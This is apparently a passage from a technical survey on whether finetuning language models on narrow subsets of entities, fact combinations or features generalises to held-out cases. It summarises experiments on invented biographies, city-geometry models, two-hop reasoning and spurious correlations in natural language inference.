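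Another probe received only the person's full name. Its accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the finetuned models on people outside the finetuning set. Finetuning could teach the model to output an attribute for everyone if the probe could read that attribute from the name alone. When the attribute depended on the preceding sentences, finetuning on half of the people taught the model only those people's answers.

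Partial shuffling gave a similar result. The researchers kept the facts in three fixed pairs, such as birth date before birth city, and shuffled only the order of the pairs. The model then predicted the second fact of a pair much better after seeing the first.

These results are for models that read from left to right. A model that fills in masked words, like BERT, did badly on most attributes, however varied the biographies were. It can often predict a masked word from the words around it, for example "Bellevue" from the state abbreviation "WA", so it can usually fill in the city without storing it with the person. It did well on birth dates, where the month, day and year don't help predict one another.

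### Varied text about other people

Most people have few texts written about them, so a requirement that every person's facts appear in several wordings would be hard to meet. To test whether varied wording for some people is enough, the researchers added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000 people kept a single shuffled biography each. The researchers finetuned the model only on questions about celebrities and tested it on the original group.

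Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although the pretraining text about these people had not changed. With biographies that another language model, Llama, had written in a more natural style, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. Probes showed that the model now stored the attributes of people in the original group more directly with their names.

The choice of people for the finetuning questions hardly mattered. Questions about half of the original group gave almost the same result as questions about celebrities. Ghosal and colleagues found that this choice does matter in web-trained models, which recall many facts only weakly. In the biography experiments, the model had almost perfectly memorised even the biographies of people who had only one, which may be why finetuning on celebrities had no advantage.

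The added text has to resemble the text about the other people. Replacing the celebrity biographies with Wikipedia articles and books improved the model's English but didn't let it answer questions about the other people. The celebrity biographies also helped less if their sentences were shuffled while those in the other people's biographies kept a fixed order.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives some evidence from real facts. It pretrained GPT-2 from scratch on films and their directors, then finetuned it on questions about some of the films. Accuracy on the remaining films rose with more phrasings per fact in pretraining and with a larger finetuning set. According to *Facts in Stats* (2025), low variety in the training data may be a problem even without finetuning.

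### Mixing the questions with the biographies

A model can also learn to answer questions about everyone from one biography each if pretraining includes the questions about half of the people. Allen-Zhu and Li call this mixed training. When questions made up 80 per cent of the training text, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, or 77.7 per cent when Llama had written the biographies.

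The model first learned the answers for the people it had questions about, and learned their biographies soon afterwards. Much later, it learned the other people's biographies and began to answer questions about them. It answered these better when questions made up a larger share of the training mix. Allen-Zhu and Li think that training on questions leads the model to store facts under each person's name, and that it then stores the remaining biographies in the same way.

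In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) obtained a similar result while preparing to study how to remove knowledge from models. They trained GPT-2 models of 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, together with questions about half of the people. The models scored about 80 per cent on questions about the others. Some of these people had ten times as many biographies, in varied wording. The models learned to answer questions about them sooner, but by the end of training they scored about as well on questions about everyone else.

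This is only a partial replication. Krishnan and colleagues had no separate finetuning stage, so they confirmed that mixed training works but did not test whether finetuning after pretraining fails. They also scored answers with Rouge-L, which gives credit for partly correct answers, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only exact ones.

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared both procedures in larger models with broad pretraining: Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Qwen-3 (4 billion). Each model learned 10,000 invented biographies, with the facts in a fixed order, and questions about half of the people. One version of each model learned the biographies first and the questions afterwards. The other learned both together and scored over 38 points higher on questions about the remaining people. Broad pretraining did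 not make up for learning the biographies before the questions.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to read answers off the model's activations while it processed questions about the first half, then applied the probe to the other half. In the Llama model trained in two stages, the probe recovered most facts when the input was the person's biography, but failed on most of them when the input was a question. The model had stored the facts, but the question did not produce the internal state from which it could read them. In the model with mixed training, the two kinds of input produced similar states. For one attribute, the similarity exceeded the level that usually allowed recall in 76 per cent of the people, compared with 20 per cent after two-stage training.

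### Facts that pretraining barely stored

In the biography experiments, the model had memorised every fact before the test. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) looked at facts that a web-trained model has hardly learned. These were the identifying numbers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms. The number for "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739, which can't be worked out from the word.

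In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was finetuned with LoRA on 400 terms and their numbers, and another 400 terms were held out. The model already knew 21 of the held-out terms. Over 20 epochs, it gave the right number at least once for 22 of the other 379, or 5.8 per cent. By contrast, in a parallel experiment on 800 terms for symptoms and other signs of disease, the model memorised 71.9 per cent of the terms it trained on.

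Before finetuning, the model already had latent knowledge of most of the 22 terms. The researchers drew 50 random answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge if at least one was right. It had latent knowledge of about 40 of the held-out terms. At any point in training, these terms were about 14 times as likely to become correct as the others, after adjusting for how often the term and its number appear in the medical literature. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 43.

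Even 5.8 per cent may overstate how much carried over. The count includes any term the model got right at one of the 20 checkpoints, and a half-known answer could occasionally become the top answer by chance. Finetuning a model on unrelated material would show how often this happens, but the study has no such comparison.

Finetuning also caused the model to give wrong answers, at some point, for 24 of the 43 terms it knew at the start. This loss was more common among held-out terms, so it must have affected more than half of the 21 held-out terms the model had known. Latent knowledge gave no detectable protection, but including a term in the finetuning set made the model about 90 per cent less likely to lose it at any given time.

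Finetuning therefore fails to carry over for different reasons with the gene terms and the biographies. A model that has learned a single fixed biography of a person stores the fact but can't recall it from the person's name. For most gene terms, repeated sampling gives little sign that the model has stored the fact, and finetuning on questions about other terms can't teach it.

### Answers in the supplied text

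None of this matters much if the model can read the answer in the prompt instead of recalling it. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) trained a model to answer questions such as "What is Albert Einstein's alma mater?" from a sentence in the prompt, or to indicate that the sentence doesn't contain the answer. The model was an older recurrent network with no pretraining apart from a fixed table of word vectors.

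The tests used three kinds of new question. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

| What was new in the test | F1 |
|---|---|
| The entity and the sentence | about 90% |
| The wording of the question | 83% (87% with familiar wording) |
| The relation | 41% at best |

Finetuning on some entities mostly carried over to new ones. After a phrase like "was awarded a PhD by", the next words usually name the university, whoever the sentence is about, so a rule learned on some people works for others. In a sample of 50 of the remaining errors, the researchers attributed 36 per cent to mistakes in the data and 42 per cent to answers that were slightly too long or too short, so many of the errors were not failures to transfer.

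New relations were much harder because the model had to work out what kind of answer the question called for and how a sentence might express it. Learning several wordings of each question helped with both new relations and new entities. On new entities, a model that had seen only one wording per relation scored 76 per cent.

Levy and colleagues divided the entities at random and trained on a million examples, however, so the training entities were not narrow and the new people resembled the ones in training. Their result shows that a model doesn't need stored knowledge of an entity to read a fact about it, but it doesn't show how few or how similar the training entities can be for this to work on new ones.

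### A model with no broad first stage

*It's All Training* (2026) describes an extreme case of restricting entities, in which models get no broad pretraining. They learn in a single stage from about 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, which language models wrote from roughly 58,000 articles, nearly all from Wikipedia. The largest model has 13 billion parameters and uses about one billion of them for each token.

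This model was prompted for facts about 500 entities from the original articles and 600 others with their own Wikipedia articles. Another language model split each answer into claims and compared them with Wikipedia. Precision is the share of correct claims among those that Wikipedia either supports or contradicts, counting only responses in which the model attempted an answer. For comparison, the test included OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token.

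| Model | Declined, entities in the set | Declined, other entities | Precision, entities in the set | Precision, other entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the synthetic text | 19.8% | 66.8% | 81.8% | 61.7% |
| OLMoE | 0.8% | 7.2% | 82.7% | 81.1% |

About half of the 600 names appeared in the synthetic text. For the other half, the synthetic model declined to answer 74 per cent of the time, and its precision when it did answer fell to 55 per cent.

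Apart from incidental mentions, the model's training data contained nothing about the other entities, so the experiment can't show whether narrow finetuning makes a model lose facts it had already learned about such entities or helps it use them. A broadly pretrained model finetuned on the same text might answer many of the questions and decline to answer less often.

The habit of declining did extend beyond the original articles. The model learned it from text about one set of entities and applied it to unfamiliar ones, much as Kang and colleagues' models answered unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". This was partly by design, since a fifth of the training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The experiment didn't include a version without these questions, so we can't tell how often a model with the same limited knowledge would decline without that training. The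 model still attempted an answer for a third of the unfamiliar entities, and 38 per cent of the claims that could be checked were wrong.

### What pretraining has to provide

The biography experiments suggest that pretraining must store a fact about every entity in a form that lets the model retrieve it from the entity's name. Mehri and Schütze tested a version of this idea in eleven web-trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

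They used 70 relations that the models already partly knew, such as the continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words. If $e(u)$ is the original answer for subject $u$ and $\pi$ is a random pairing of answers with labels, the new fact is

$$\text{label}(u) = \pi(e(u))$$

If Europe is paired with "crab" and Asia with "zebra", Paris is labeled "crab" and Tokyo "zebra". The researchers finetuned all the weights of each model on these labels for some of the subjects, without telling it about the pairing, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can answer "crab" for Munich only if it uses what it already knows about the two cities. Every model learned its finetuning labels perfectly, so training accuracy does not predict which relations will carry over.

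Before finetuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's activations at the end of the subject's name. The probe's accuracy predicted most of the difference between relations in accuracy on held-out subjects. Within each model, the correlation between the two was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 with all their controls applied together, including one for how well the model could state the original answers.

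That control matters most here because it separates knowing a fact from being able to build on it. When a model gave the wrong label, the label also matched an answer that the probe ranked highly for that subject more often than one that the model itself ranked highly. If a model labeled Munich "zebra", for example, the probe had probably placed Munich in Asia.

This evidence is correlational, since nobody changed how a web-trained model stores a relation and then repeated the finetuning. Allen-Zhu and Li made that kind of change, but only in small models and with invented people. Together, the two sets of results suggest when finetuning on a subset of entities is enough. The pretraining text must have contained the relevant fact about each of the other entities, and the model must have stored it in a form that is linearly readable from the name. Varied descriptions of those entities, varied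 descriptions of similar entities, and questions mixed into pretraining each produce such storage. More finetuning on the same subset is a poor substitute, since it still failed in the biography experiments after up to 50,000 steps.

Trainers can check the second condition before finetuning, because Mehri and Schütze fitted their probe only on the subjects they later used for finetuning. For the 50 people, trainers would test whether a probe trained on some of the names can predict the birthplaces of the others. But the probe would give no information about Lisbon, because the answers include only three cities.

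## Finetuning on some combinations of entities and testing on others

To study missing combinations, Yang and Park finetuned small transformers on a new kind of geometry question about 5,175 cities. Each finetuning question uses cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mix the two groups. Pretraining covered every city and finetuning covered the task, so only the combinations are new in the test.

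Each city appears only as an arbitrary identifier, such as p_6400. The pretraining text consists of solved problems of seven kinds, such as finding the distance between two cities, and mixes the two groups freely. The text never includes a city's coordinates, so the model has to infer where the cities lie. The new task asks for the signed angle between the line from city $c_1$ to city $c_2$ and the line from $c_3$ to $c_4$. An answer within 10 degrees of the true angle counts as correct. Random guessing scores about 6 per cent, and always giving the most common angle scores 10 per cent.

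### Similar pretraining loss, different results

Yang and Park pretrained the same network 278 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The final pretraining losses were all within 5 per cent of each other. After identical finetuning, accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

| Accuracy on mixed questions | Number of runs |
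|---|---|
| 40% or more | 3 |
| 30 to 40% | 12 |
| 20.5 to 30% | 47 |
| 20.5% or less | 216 |

The lowest boundary is just above the best score of models whose pretraining never related the two groups, so more than three quarters of the runs show no clear sign of transfer. These figures are slightly high because they give each run's best score at any point. Two runs in the 30 to 40 per cent row had fallen to between 25 and 27 per cent by the end of finetuning.

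The differences came mostly from pretraining. When the researchers finetuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each, the choice of pretrained model accounted for 74 per cent of the variance. Pretraining loss did little to identify the good models. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, only 2 scored above 30 per cent on mixed questions, compared with 15 of all 278. The researchers also paired the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine. A run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights performed with other data orders nor how its data order performed with other initial weights.

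They call this a representation lottery. In their view, the seed determines which internal map of the cities a model forms in pretraining, and that map determines how well the model can generalise after finetuning.

### Why the narrow questions reveal so little

The median run answered 89 per cent of new within-group questions correctly. Many runs that failed on mixed questions scored as well on the within-group ones as the best runs did.

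One reason is that within-group questions can't detect whether the two halves of the map fit together. Write $\theta_{12}$ for the direction of the first line and $\theta_{34}$ for the direction of the second, so that the right answer is $\theta_{34} - \theta_{12}$. Now suppose that the model's map of the Americas is turned by an angle $\varphi$ relative to its map of everywhere else. For four American cities, the error cancels:

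$$(\theta_{34} + \varphi) - (\theta_{12} + \varphi) = \theta_{34} - \theta_{12}$$

If only the first line is in the Americas, the answer is off by $\varphi$. A map turned by 30 degrees would therefore give correct answers to every finetuning question but wrong answers to every question comparing an American line with one elsewhere.

This explains what the finetuning questions don't determine, but not why the runs differed. Their pretraining had related the two groups, and some of the pretraining tasks also limit how far either half of the map can turn. Yang and Park found no simple difference between the runs that explained their results. For example, they tested whether a linear probe trained to read coordinates in one group also worked in the other. The probe's score and several other summaries of the map barely predicted accuracy on mixed questions, with correlations of 0.16 or less.

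Their explanation is that finetuning fits the new questions by reshaping the model's representations, whether or not the task requires it. Runs whose weights changed more in finetuning tended to do worse on mixed questions (correlation −0.40). This is similar to feature distortion, except that here the damage affects inputs the model saw in training when they appear in new combinations.

To test the idea, they added a penalty on representational change to the loss:

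$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert h_5(x) - h_5^{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_5(x)$ stands for the activations after the fifth of six layers, and $h_5^{\text{ref}}(x)$ for a copy of the model's own earlier activations, updated at intervals. With the penalty, many models could no longer fit the narrow questions. Accuracy on within-group questions ranged from 10 to 86 per cent, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. A high score on narrow data is therefore more informative about accuracy on mixed questions if the model could not rebuild its representations to get it.

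The penalty is more useful as a test than as a remedy. The researchers applied a fixed-reference version to four models that had scored 10 to 23 per cent on mixed questions after ordinary finetuning. Two of them improved to between 30 and 40 per cent, and the other two stayed near chance. The penalty also more than halved one model's error on an old pretraining task after finetuning, but it had no effect on the other three models' error.

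A probe can find some of the promising models before finetuning. Yang and Park trained one on within-group questions to predict the angle from the pretrained model's activations just before the answer. The top tenth of models by probe score included 7 of the 15 that later exceeded 30 per cent, far more than expected by chance.

### Supplying the map, or copying it

The evidence so far is correlational, so Yang and Park also changed the representations directly. In one experiment, they added a signal computed from each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout pretraining and finetuning. In a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so each city still had a consistent signal but the signals didn't match the cities' true locations.

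| Coordinates supplied | Within-group questions | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 17% |
| Shuffled | 87% | 17% |
| True | 97% | 90% |

The shuffled signal rules out the possibility that the model merely benefited from a clear label for each city. With the right map, narrow questions were enough to teach the model to do the task on mixed sets too. The result is an upper limit, since the model read the coordinates from the signal instead of building its own map. When the researchers removed the signal, its accuracy fell to chance or below. The experiment also used a different implementation, with eight pretraining tasks and some pretraining data mixed into finetuning, so the 17 per cent isn't comparable with the scores of the 278 runs.

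The researchers also tested a more realistic case, whether one model's learned map can help another. They took one of the best runs as a teacher and trained poor runs to match its activations on ordinary pretraining text, which they call representation distillation. They kept this loss on during finetuning. For comparison, they trained the same models to match the teacher's next-token predictions, which copies its behaviour. The table includes a third recipient whose pretraining never related the two groups, although its teacher's did.

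| Accuracy on mixed questions | Poor run A | Poor run B | Groups never related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 9.6% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| After copying the teacher's behaviour | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Copying the teacher's representations | 28.0% | 27.1% | 32.0% |

The two poor runs already agreed with the teacher on 81 per cent of tokens, and copying its behaviour raised this only to 83 or 84 per cent. The difference between good and poor runs was evidently hard to see in their output on pretraining text.

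The copied map was easily damaged by later finetuning. When the recipients first copied the map and were then finetuned as usual, one reached 20 per cent on mixed questions before dropping to 13, and the other reached only 10. Keeping each recipient's activations close to those it had after copying gave 16 and 17 per cent. The full improvement required using the teacher's activations as a target throughout finetuning, so it came partly from protecting the map and not only from installing it.

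Better teachers also improved the recipient more. The researchers used 274 of the runs as teachers, copying each one separately into the same poor recipient. Every teacher improved the recipient somewhat, even though most had done badly themselves. The recipient's score had a correlation of 0.70 with the score the teacher had reached when finetuned with the penalty on representational change. In a shorter test with 29 teachers, the teachers' scores after ordinary finetuning did not predict the improvement.

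Models whose pretraining had kept the two groups apart were the hardest to improve by other means. None of 30 finetuning runs from such models exceeded 20 per cent on mixed questions. Yang and Park then trained such models further on all seven pretraining tasks, using problems that mixed the groups. These problems supplied the missing relations, but only after the two maps had formed, and none of 25 runs exceeded 20 per cent afterwards. Copying representations did work, even though the angle questions still never mixed the groups.

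### The missing comparison

Yang and Park did not finetune any model on angle questions that mix the two groups, so their study shows how much outcomes vary under narrow finetuning but not how much the narrowing worsens them.

The models with separated groups come closest to such a control, but there the researchers changed the pretraining data, or added mixed problems of the old kinds, and kept the angle questions narrow. The gap between the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of narrow finetuning data either, because mixed questions may be harder, and the four kinds of mixed question already differ in difficulty. Measuring that effect would require a second finetuning run from each of the 278 pretrained models, using the same number of questions but with the groups mixed, and the same test for both runs. It would also show whether the lottery occurs only with narrow data or whether poor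 models would learn poorly from broad data too.

### Adding new cities through a single task

Park had earlier run the reverse test in almost the same world, keeping the tasks familiar but adding 100 invented cities, named Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean. The model learned about these cities through one of its seven kinds of problem and then had to use them in the other six.

The finetuning set had 100,000 problems of the chosen kind, each involving at least one Atlantis city. Park added 20,000 problems from pretraining to limit forgetting, and a few hundred problems of each kind that didn't involve Atlantis, so that the model would keep answering every kind. The score for each task runs from 0, if the model didn't improve on problems about Atlantis, to 1, if it did as well on them as on problems about real cities.

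Results depended heavily on the finetuning task. When the model learned about Atlantis through angle problems, it improved considerably on every kind of Atlantis problem, but when it learned through distance problems, it could solve only distance problems about the new cities.

The model failed even though the data contained enough information to locate the new cities. Distances to three known cities that don't lie on one line determine a point on a plane, and the set contained on average at least 1,000 distances for each new city. The model learned to answer from these data without placing the new cities on the map it used for everything else.

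Park then finetuned on every pair of tasks. If the tasks don't interfere, a model that learns from both should do at least as well on each test as the better of the two would alone:

$$\text{Imp}_i(D_j \cup D_k) = \max\big(\text{Imp}_i(D_j),\, \text{Imp}_i(D_k)\big)$$

Here $\text{Imp}_i(D)$ is the improvement on task $i$ after finetuning on data $D$. Pairs that included distance often fell short of this, so adding distance problems to a useful task often made the model worse at using the new cities in other tasks. Adding the wrong kind of variety to finetuning data can evidently do harm.

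Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates off the activations for 4,000 real cities and then applied it to the new Atlantis cities. When distance was one of the two finetuning tasks, the probe's errors on Atlantis were nearly ten times as large as when it was not. When Atlantis was in the pretraining data, the probe located it as accurately as any real city, so an ocean location is not hard to represent. Finetuning on distance caused the same problem in a model with about four times as many parameters.

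Models trained from scratch on different single tasks arranged the cities in clearly different ways. Park calls distance a divergent task because it produced a thread-like arrangement that was the least similar to the others. The similarity between two single-task models partly predicted how well finetuning on Atlantis in one task would carry over to the other. This is odd because the finetuned model had learned all seven tasks together and appeared to use one map for them. Park suggests that finetuning on a divergent task changes parts of the representation that the other tasks don't use, but does not identify those parts, and presents the link between similarity and carryover as a correlation.

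### Facts that never appear in combination

Experiments can also restrict combinations by using two-hop questions. To answer "In which country was Dante born?", a model can combine the facts that Dante was born in Florence and that Florence is in Italy. The question doesn't mention Florence, which is called the bridge entity. The question becomes much easier if the model writes out "Florence" first, so these experiments require the model to answer immediately.

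The modern form of the test comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained a small GPT-2-style transformer from random weights, so their experiment restricts combinations within one training stage and involves no finetuning. The training data described an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The model saw 5 per cent of these 40,000 facts only on their own, while facts from the other 95 per cent also appeared in two-hop questions.

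The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions correctly, even when it had seen the facts in other combinations. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on new combinations of those facts was almost perfect. Generalising long after fitting the training data is called grokking. On questions that combined two of the set-aside facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

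Wang and colleagues explain the late success by how much the network has to store. Their training set had about 274,000 two-hop questions, or 7.2 for every fact that occurred in them. A network that memorises everything must store the answers to these questions as well as the 40,000 facts. A network that looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Regularisation eventually favours the solution that stores less. If this explanation is right, a larger ratio of questions to facts should speed up the switch to that solution. It did, and a larger world with the same ratio made no difference.

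The same arrangement explains the failure. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, and training doesn't lead them to store a fact that is never used in that step. If a fact about Florence was set aside, the copy in the lower layers doesn't help, because the model identifies Florence only after those layers have finished.

A second task supports this account. The model had to compare two entities, for instance by age, and it succeeded even when both facts came from the set-aside group. It can look up both ages at once in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

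### Which of the two facts has to be familiar

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) later separated the two positions by testing every arrangement of facts that had and hadn't appeared in two-hop training questions.

| First fact | Second fact | New two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Learned after long training |
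| Seen only alone | Seen in combinations | Learned later still |
| Seen in combinations | Seen only alone | Not learned |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Not learned |

The restriction applies to individual facts and their positions. Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second position in all training questions but left them in the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second position, though its other answers did not get worse. In the running example, practice with "Florence is in Italy" as a second step would help with questions about anyone born in Florence, but not with questions about anyone born in Lisbon.

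In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern and examined its causes. They replaced the model's internal state for the bridge entity with the state that a different fact about the same entity produces. The swap began to work at the same point in training as the model began answering the corresponding two-hop questions correctly, first for facts seen in combinations and later for the others. Success thus depended on the model representing Florence the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

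The second step was to compare how the upper layers handle single facts and two-hop questions. On a single fact, a linear formula predicted the final activations almost perfectly from those of the middle layer. The lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only converted it into output. Training on a fact alone therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look it up.

Training the upper layers on the set-aside facts, in the form of internal activations, substantially improved performance on the questions that had failed. Separately, making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that both steps draw on the same stored facts, allowed the network to learn all four kinds of question. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies longer chains of facts in transformers that also reuse layers. Reusing layers may not solve the problem completely, however.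 *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a two-hop circuit in a network of this type may not carry over to new facts as expected.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed how the training data presented the facts and left the network unchanged. They used a smaller world of 200 entities and 20 relations, and again set aside 5 per cent of the facts. Every fact appeared both in its usual form and with a placeholder token that moved it to the position of the second step in a two-hop question. The training data contained no new combinations, but the model eventually answered all the questions about combinations of set-aside facts.

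They then removed parts of this design one at a time:

- When only the set-aside facts appeared in the new format, the model failed on combinations of them.
- When only some of the set-aside facts did, it succeeded on only some of the questions. In the larger world of the 2024 experiment, this partial version did not work.
- Without any two-hop training questions, it failed on all combinations, including those of ordinary facts.

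So the model needed practice at combining facts, and the facts it practiced on had to share a format with the others. Venuto and Venuto hypothesize that the shared format leads the model to process both groups of facts in the same way. As with the biographies, how the text presents a fact can matter more than whether the questions cover it. A failure on held-out combinations doesn't necessarily mean that the architecture can't handle them.

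*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes another change to the data, which trains the model to map each bridge entity to itself. The model can then answer two-hop questions correctly without any two-hop training, but this seems to work only in simpler settings. When Venuto and Venuto tried it in their harder setting, again without two-hop training, the model did not learn to combine facts.

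### Two-hop questions in pretrained models

Models with broad pretraining can combine a fact learned in finetuning with one learned in pretraining. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models finetuned on about 20 invented facts could use them as the first step of a two-hop question if the second fact came from pretraining. The models failed when both facts were invented and learned separately. This fits the pattern in the small models, because a fact from ordinary text has probably appeared in many combinations. Alternatively, models may store facts from pretraining differently from facts they learn in finetuning.

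Yang and Park used two-hop questions to test whether their lottery also occurs in language models. They finetuned Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, each of which has public versions from ten pretraining seeds. The finetuning text described an invented world of 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and gave every person's city and every city's country. It also included questions about the countries of 240 of the people, and the test used questions about the countries of the other 160.

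After ordinary finetuning, accuracy on the held-out people ranged across seeds from 21 to 32 per cent for the smaller model and from 30 to 54 per cent for the larger one. Chance is 5 per cent. These scores are much higher than the zero in the 2024 experiment, but this test is also easier. If people are spread evenly over the cities, each city appears in the two-hop questions of about four people, so the model has nearly always practised combining the second fact with others. Only the first fact has not been used in a combination before, and small models also eventually learn to handle this case.

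Copying representations from a better seed improved the weak seeds. The control in the table penalises departures from the weak model's own activations at the same layers. The ranges cover several penalty strengths and, for the larger model, two layers near the output and two teachers.

| Weak model | Ordinary finetuning | Held to its own activations | Held to the teacher's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
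| 160 million parameters | 22% | 26% | 40% |
| 410 million, first seed | 28% | 34 to 42% | 47 to 56% |
| 410 million, second seed | 37% | 31 to 37% | 48 to 55% |

Copying the teacher's behaviour again made little difference, even when the two models agreed on 92 to 96 per cent of tokens. Copying from early layers helped no more than the control. With the larger model, the researchers first tried shallower layers and stronger penalties, and copying was no better than the control in any setting. They then moved to deeper layers and weaker penalties, so the table shows the method's results after some adjustment.

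The people and cities were also new to Pythia, unlike the cities in the geometry experiments, which the models knew from pretraining. The differences between seeds must therefore come from how well a pretrained model can learn and combine new facts, not from an existing map of these particular entities. One of the two teachers for the larger model scored only 30 per cent after ordinary finetuning, but did much better with the penalty on representational change. Its pretrained representations could support the two-hop questions, but ordinary finetuning on the narrower set of questions made poor use of them.

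## Which feature the model picks when several fit the narrow data

If everyone born in Rome in the set of 50 people has an Italian name, and nobody else does, the finetuning data leave the model free to use either the stored birthplace or the name. A linear model with two features shows how pretraining can tilt the choice. Let the features have strengths $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and let both occur in every finetuning example, where the right output is 1. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, they contribute $b_1 = w_1\phi_1$ and $b_2 = w_2\phi_2$ to the output, and any split with $b_1 + b_2 = 1$ fits the data perfectly. If the weights start at zero and the output is too low by $e$, a training step adds $\eta e\phi_1$ to $w_1$ and $\eta e\phi_2$ to $w_2$. The contributions therefore grow with the squares of the strengths, and training ends at

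$$b_1 = \frac{\phi_1^2}{\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{\phi_2^2}{\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2}$$

If feature 1 is three times as strong as feature 2, it contributes 90 per cent of the output when both are present. An input with only feature 2 then produces an output of 0.1, although feature 2 predicted the answer perfectly throughout training.

In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers finetuned a language model to tell code from prose, but all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the texts by language. They suggest that language is in some sense a stronger feature than code.

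### Word overlap and rare counterexamples

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models relied on three simple rules: a sentence implies any sentence made from its words, any run of consecutive words in it, and any complete clause inside it. These rules often give the right answer, but "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". The researchers built a test set, HANS, with many examples where the rules fail. BERT did very poorly on it after finetuning on MNLI, a standard dataset for the task.

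A few MNLI examples, less than 0.1 per cent of the dataset, contradict the rules. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that pretrained models are more robust because they can generalise from a few such counterexamples. In their experiments on inference and paraphrase detection, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch when counterexamples were scarce. Training on suitable additional tasks at the same time helped in extreme cases, mainly because the models learned more from the few counterexamples they had.

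Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tracked models' use of the overlap rule during finetuning. They tested each model on the part of HANS where the two sentences share nearly all their words. The overlap rule is right on half of these examples and wrong on the other half. Each figure is the median percentage of correct answers over six runs.

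| Model and passes through MNLI | Ordinary test | HANS, rule right | HANS, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT base, 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT large, 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT large, 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa large, 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa large, 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Very little of this shows up in scores on the ordinary test. Between the first and the sixth pass, BERT base gained 0.7 points on that test and 40 points on the examples that contradict the rule.

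Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the rule by the difference between the two HANS scores, and BERT base improved a great deal on that measure. But its average over the two halves rose only from about 50 to 53 per cent, so it had stopped following the rule without learning much to replace it. RoBERTa large did learn something better, averaging 96 per cent. The team ran the same test on paraphrase detection, and even the best model got only 42 per cent of the examples that contradict the rule right.

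Tu and colleagues had found that larger models and longer finetuning helped only marginally. Bandel and colleagues consider the benefit consistent and much larger, at least for word overlap. They think it starts in pretraining, because the larger pretrained models were better mainly at predicting unusual sentences. Their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 15 to 33 per cent lower than that of the smaller versions on unusual sentences, but only 4 to 8 per cent lower on common ones. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't test whether predicting rare sentences better makes a model handle rare counterexamples better.

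### Ease of extraction against evidence

These results seemed to conflict with another line of research. Researchers who trained probes on pretrained models found that they could read rich grammatical structure off the activations, yet the same models ignored this structure after finetuning and relied on word overlap. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021) proposes that two quantities together predict which feature a finetuned model uses:

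- Extractability: how easily a probe can read the feature off the model's activations after pretraining.
- Evidence: how often the feature and the label occur together in the finetuning data.

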